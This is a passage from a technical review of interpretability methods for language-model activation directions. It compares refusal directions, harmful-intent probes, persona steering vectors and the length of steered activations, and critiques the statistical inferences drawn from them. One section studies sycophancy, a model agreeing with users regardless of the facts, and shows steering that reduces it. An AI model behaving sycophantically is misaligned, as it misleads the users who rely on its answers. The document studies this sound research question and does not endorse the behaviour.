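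In the opposite experiment, the self-reference direction raised the use of phrases such as "as a language model" in answers to harmful requests from 0.2 to 2.8 per 100 tokens. Khindkar and Povarova interpret the smaller rise as a real asymmetry between the directions. The cosine between two directions is the same in either order, so it cannot represent such an asymmetry. But the size of the asymmetry depends on the scale, since the harmful-request direction produced the larger absolute increase and the self-reference direction the larger relative one (13-fold against fourfold). The two experiments also counted words from different lists, so equal counts need not mean equally strong effects.

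### Matched controls for two kinds of refusal

Son and colleagues avoided a shared baseline by giving each refusal its own control. They still found the highest cosines of the three studies, perhaps because matching removes differences in topic that would otherwise make the two directions less similar. The prompts in each set also share a template, which could raise the cosine if it affects both differences. Estimating one direction from half of the 20 topic categories and the other from the rest would remove most of this effect.

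The published values come from the layer with the highest cosine in each model, which makes them somewhat too high. The cosines stayed elevated in later layers, so the choice of layer probably matters less than the shared templates.

Son and colleagues also split each direction into a common part, along the line halfway between the two, and a specific part perpendicular to it. The common part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95, which they interpret as evidence that the dominant part of each direction is shared. But the cosine C between two unit vectors fully determines this length, which is √((1 + C)/2). It is 0.92 when C = 0.70 and 0.71 even when the vectors are perpendicular.

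A probe trained on safety refusals distinguished knowledge refusals from their controls with 80 to 86% accuracy. A probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58 to 63% accurate on safety refusals, although it was about 95% accurate on knowledge refusals. The two directions may be close even though their classifiers transfer unequally. Accuracy depends on the probe's threshold, so a misplaced threshold could cause some of the gap.

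Adding either direction generally increased refusals on the control prompts, strongly in the Llama model trained for both kinds of refusal and weakly in the Gemma model. In one example, the specific part of the knowledge direction made the model express uncertainty, while the specific part of the safety direction made it cite safety concerns. The other two studies found a similar change in wording. Together, these results suggest that the angles between refusal directions reflect real differences in how models refuse, though the angles are a poor guide to whether a model refuses.

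### Nearly perpendicular directions that detect the same thing

Two directions can also be far apart and still detect the same concept. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) computed directions for harmful requests in two ways. One used the maximum of each activation coordinate over the prompt's tokens, and the other used only the last token before the model's answer. In four instruction-tuned models, the resulting directions were about 73° apart on average.

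Each direction still separated harmful from benign prompts on the other kind of activation, with an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.99. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance. If the noise were normal and equally large in all directions, and the mean difference had an AUROC of 0.99, a direction 73° away from it would have an AUROC of only about 0.75. The higher observed values suggest that the noise is smaller along that direction, which makes up for the weaker signal there.

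Llorente-Saguer also removed the last-token direction from the activations and fitted new directions. Detection using the maximum over tokens hardly changed, but detection using the last token fell by 0.19 to 0.40. A classifier can therefore detect harmfulness along more than one direction, and its accuracy doesn't show which one the model uses. The study did not test steering.

Angles did matter for a more demanding measure of detection, the share of harmful prompts detected when only 1% of benign prompts trigger a false alarm. Llorente-Saguer applied directions from four base models to their instruction-tuned versions. The table gives the changes in AUROC and in this share, relative to using the tuned model's own direction.

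| Model family | Angle between base and tuned directions | Change in AUROC | Change in share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | +0.001 | −0.006 |
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | −0.002 | −0.046 |
| Llama-3.2 | 39° | −0.010 | −0.073 |
| Gemma-3 | 73° | −0.057 | −0.576 |

In Gemma-3, the share of harmful prompts detected fell from 75% to 18%, although the AUROC was still 0.92. Whether two directions are functionally equivalent therefore depends on how strict the test is.

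### Persona vectors and sycophancy

Among steering studies, *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) most clearly separates the angle between vectors from their effect on behaviour. The researchers used about 2,000 labelled pairs to build a vector for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user whatever the facts. They compared it with existing vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge, which other researchers had extracted without sycophancy data. They tested the vectors on philosophical questions on which the user had already stated an opinion. They chose each vector's steering strength on separate questions, with some overlap between repeated splits.

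The cosine between each role vector and the sycophancy vector was between −0.17 and 0.17. The table shows how much each intervention changed the log-odds of the agreeing answer and the share of agreeing answers (in percentage points).

| Vector | Gemma 2 27B: log-odds | Gemma 2 27B: share | Qwen 3 32B: log-odds | Qwen 3 32B: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, subtracted | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
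| Skeptic, added | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate, added | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge, added | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Ten random vectors, added (average) | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

On average, the three role vectors had 68% of the sycophancy vector's effect on the log-odds in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. The Gemma result is stronger evidence because random vectors had little effect there. In Qwen, random vectors had about 40% of the role vectors' average effect and varied widely, so part of the reduction may come from any disturbance to the model. Results can also depend on the measure. In Qwen, the judge vector had 86% of the sycophancy vector's effect on the log-odds but only about a fifth of its effect on the answers.

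The signs of the cosines are more surprising than their size. In Gemma, the three role vectors had zero or positive cosines with the sycophancy vector, which points towards more sycophancy. Based on the angles alone, adding the role vectors should have left sycophancy unchanged or raised it slightly, but adding them reduced it.

A high cosine did not reliably predict similar effects either. In Gemma, Judge had a cosine of 0.65 with Peacekeeper, higher than with either of the other two critical roles. Yet at the same strength, Judge lowered the log-odds by 0.56 and Peacekeeper by only 0.05. Kelkar and colleagues caution that low cosines show geometric separation, not separate mechanisms. Nearly perpendicular vectors may still act on the same later computation.

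### Accurate probes that point in inert directions

A probe can find a direction that predicts a quantity accurately but has no effect on the model's output. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) studied this with linear regression probes. One probe predicted people's birth years from the activations of Llama 2 7B, using 8,000 prompts and 4,096 coordinates.

To test a direction, they took two people born in different decades and replaced the component of the first person's representation along that direction with the second person's. If the model uses the direction for birth years, the decade it predicts for the first person should move towards the second person's. For comparison, they also trained a direction to make this replacement work as well as possible.

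| Method | Error in predicting birth year | Error after the exchange | Angle to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression without a penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 85° |
| Regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26° |
| Direction trained on exchanges | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

The probe without a penalty was the most accurate on the data used to fit it, but exchanging its component had no more effect than doing nothing. The reason is the inverse covariance that also separates probe weights from mean differences. Along each principal component of the activations, the weight is

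covariance with the target / (variance + c),

where c depends on the penalty. Suppose the target has a standard deviation of 1. With 8,000 prompts, a component with a standard deviation of 0.01 and no relation to birth year would typically get a weight of about 1.1 by chance. A component with a standard deviation of 2 and a real correlation of 0.2 would get only 0.1. With the penalty that Emneby and colleagues selected, c is 1.25. The chance weight then shrinks to about 0.0001, while the real one falls only to 0.08.

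Emneby and colleagues fitted probes with many penalties and chose the penalty that did best in the exchange test, rather than relying on accuracy alone. Too large a penalty made the result worse again. Even the best directions only halved the error, so none captures everything the model uses to produce a birth year.

Activations varied about 13 times as much along the penalised probe's direction as along the unpenalised probe's, so the exchanges made much smaller changes along the unpenalised direction. Calling that direction "inert" therefore means only that natural variation along it doesn't affect the answer. The experiment doesn't show what a much larger push would do.

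Testing on new people would have revealed the problem in Llama. When Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of the data, the unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the penalised probe's stayed near 0.27. But in a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process, the unpenalised probe predicted held-out cases about ten times better than the penalised one and was still inert. Good prediction on new data therefore doesn't show that a model uses a direction.

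### What length adds to angle

Even when the angle of an activation encodes a concept, its length can affect the result of steering. Aparin and Gaintseva tested seven models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on four datasets covering truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Their probes barely depended on the length of the activation, and probes that used only the length performed near chance.

Ordinary steering changes angle and length together. To separate them, Aparin and Gaintseva replaced an activation of length r with

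βr(γs + √(1 − γ²) u),

where s is the concept direction and u is the direction of the part of the activation perpendicular to s. The number γ sets the cosine with the concept, and β sets the length. With γ at 0.7, raising β from 1 to 1.2 cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower values are better. The effect on the target behaviour changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points across the lengths they tried.

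They suggest that strong steering at a fixed length leaves too little room for other information. The arithmetic is consistent with this. If an activation starts perpendicular to s, turning it to a cosine of 0.7 without changing its length shrinks the rest of it to 71% of its original size. With β = 1.2, the rest shrinks to 86%. Adding a multiple of s until the cosine reaches 0.7 leaves the rest unchanged but makes the activation 40% longer.

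These results come from one layer per model and a few values of β, so they don't give a general rule for choosing the length. But they show that two interventions with the same final angle can differ greatly in their side effects. A confidence cone around s can't be used to predict that difference, because it contains no information about length.

### Precision and causation

Emneby and colleagues studied a small transformer and, in their main analysis, fitted the probe to every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, weighting each by its probability. This left no sampling error, so a confidence region for that population would have contained only the estimated direction. Yet that direction had no effect on the model's behavior. Even a direction estimated from unlimited data may therefore only be correlated with what the model uses.

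A precise estimate makes it easier to interpret a failed attempt at steering. With ρ = 0.1 and 100 pairs, for example, a steering vector provides only about 71% of the intended push at a given strength, along with an equally large push in irrelevant directions, so a weak result could be due to error in the estimate. If the vector has a reliability of 0.95 or more, the same result is better evidence that the direction itself has little effect at that layer and strength.

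Successful steering shows that adding the vector is enough to change the output. To show that the effect is specific to the direction, researchers need to compare it with the effect of random vectors of the same length, as the Qwen results for sycophancy illustrate. To show that the model normally relies on the direction, they need to remove it or swap the values that activations naturally take along it between inputs.

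The uncertainty in the estimated effect should also include the uncertainty in the direction. Khindkar and Povarova give bootstrap intervals for some of their behavioural results, but these resample the test prompts and keep the directions fixed. With ten fitting prompts per class, a different ten could give a noticeably different vector. A fuller bootstrap would also resample the fitting prompts, recompute the direction each time, and repeat the intervention. This takes a lot of computation, but a few dozen resampled directions would show whether the effect depends on which prompts were used to fit the direction.
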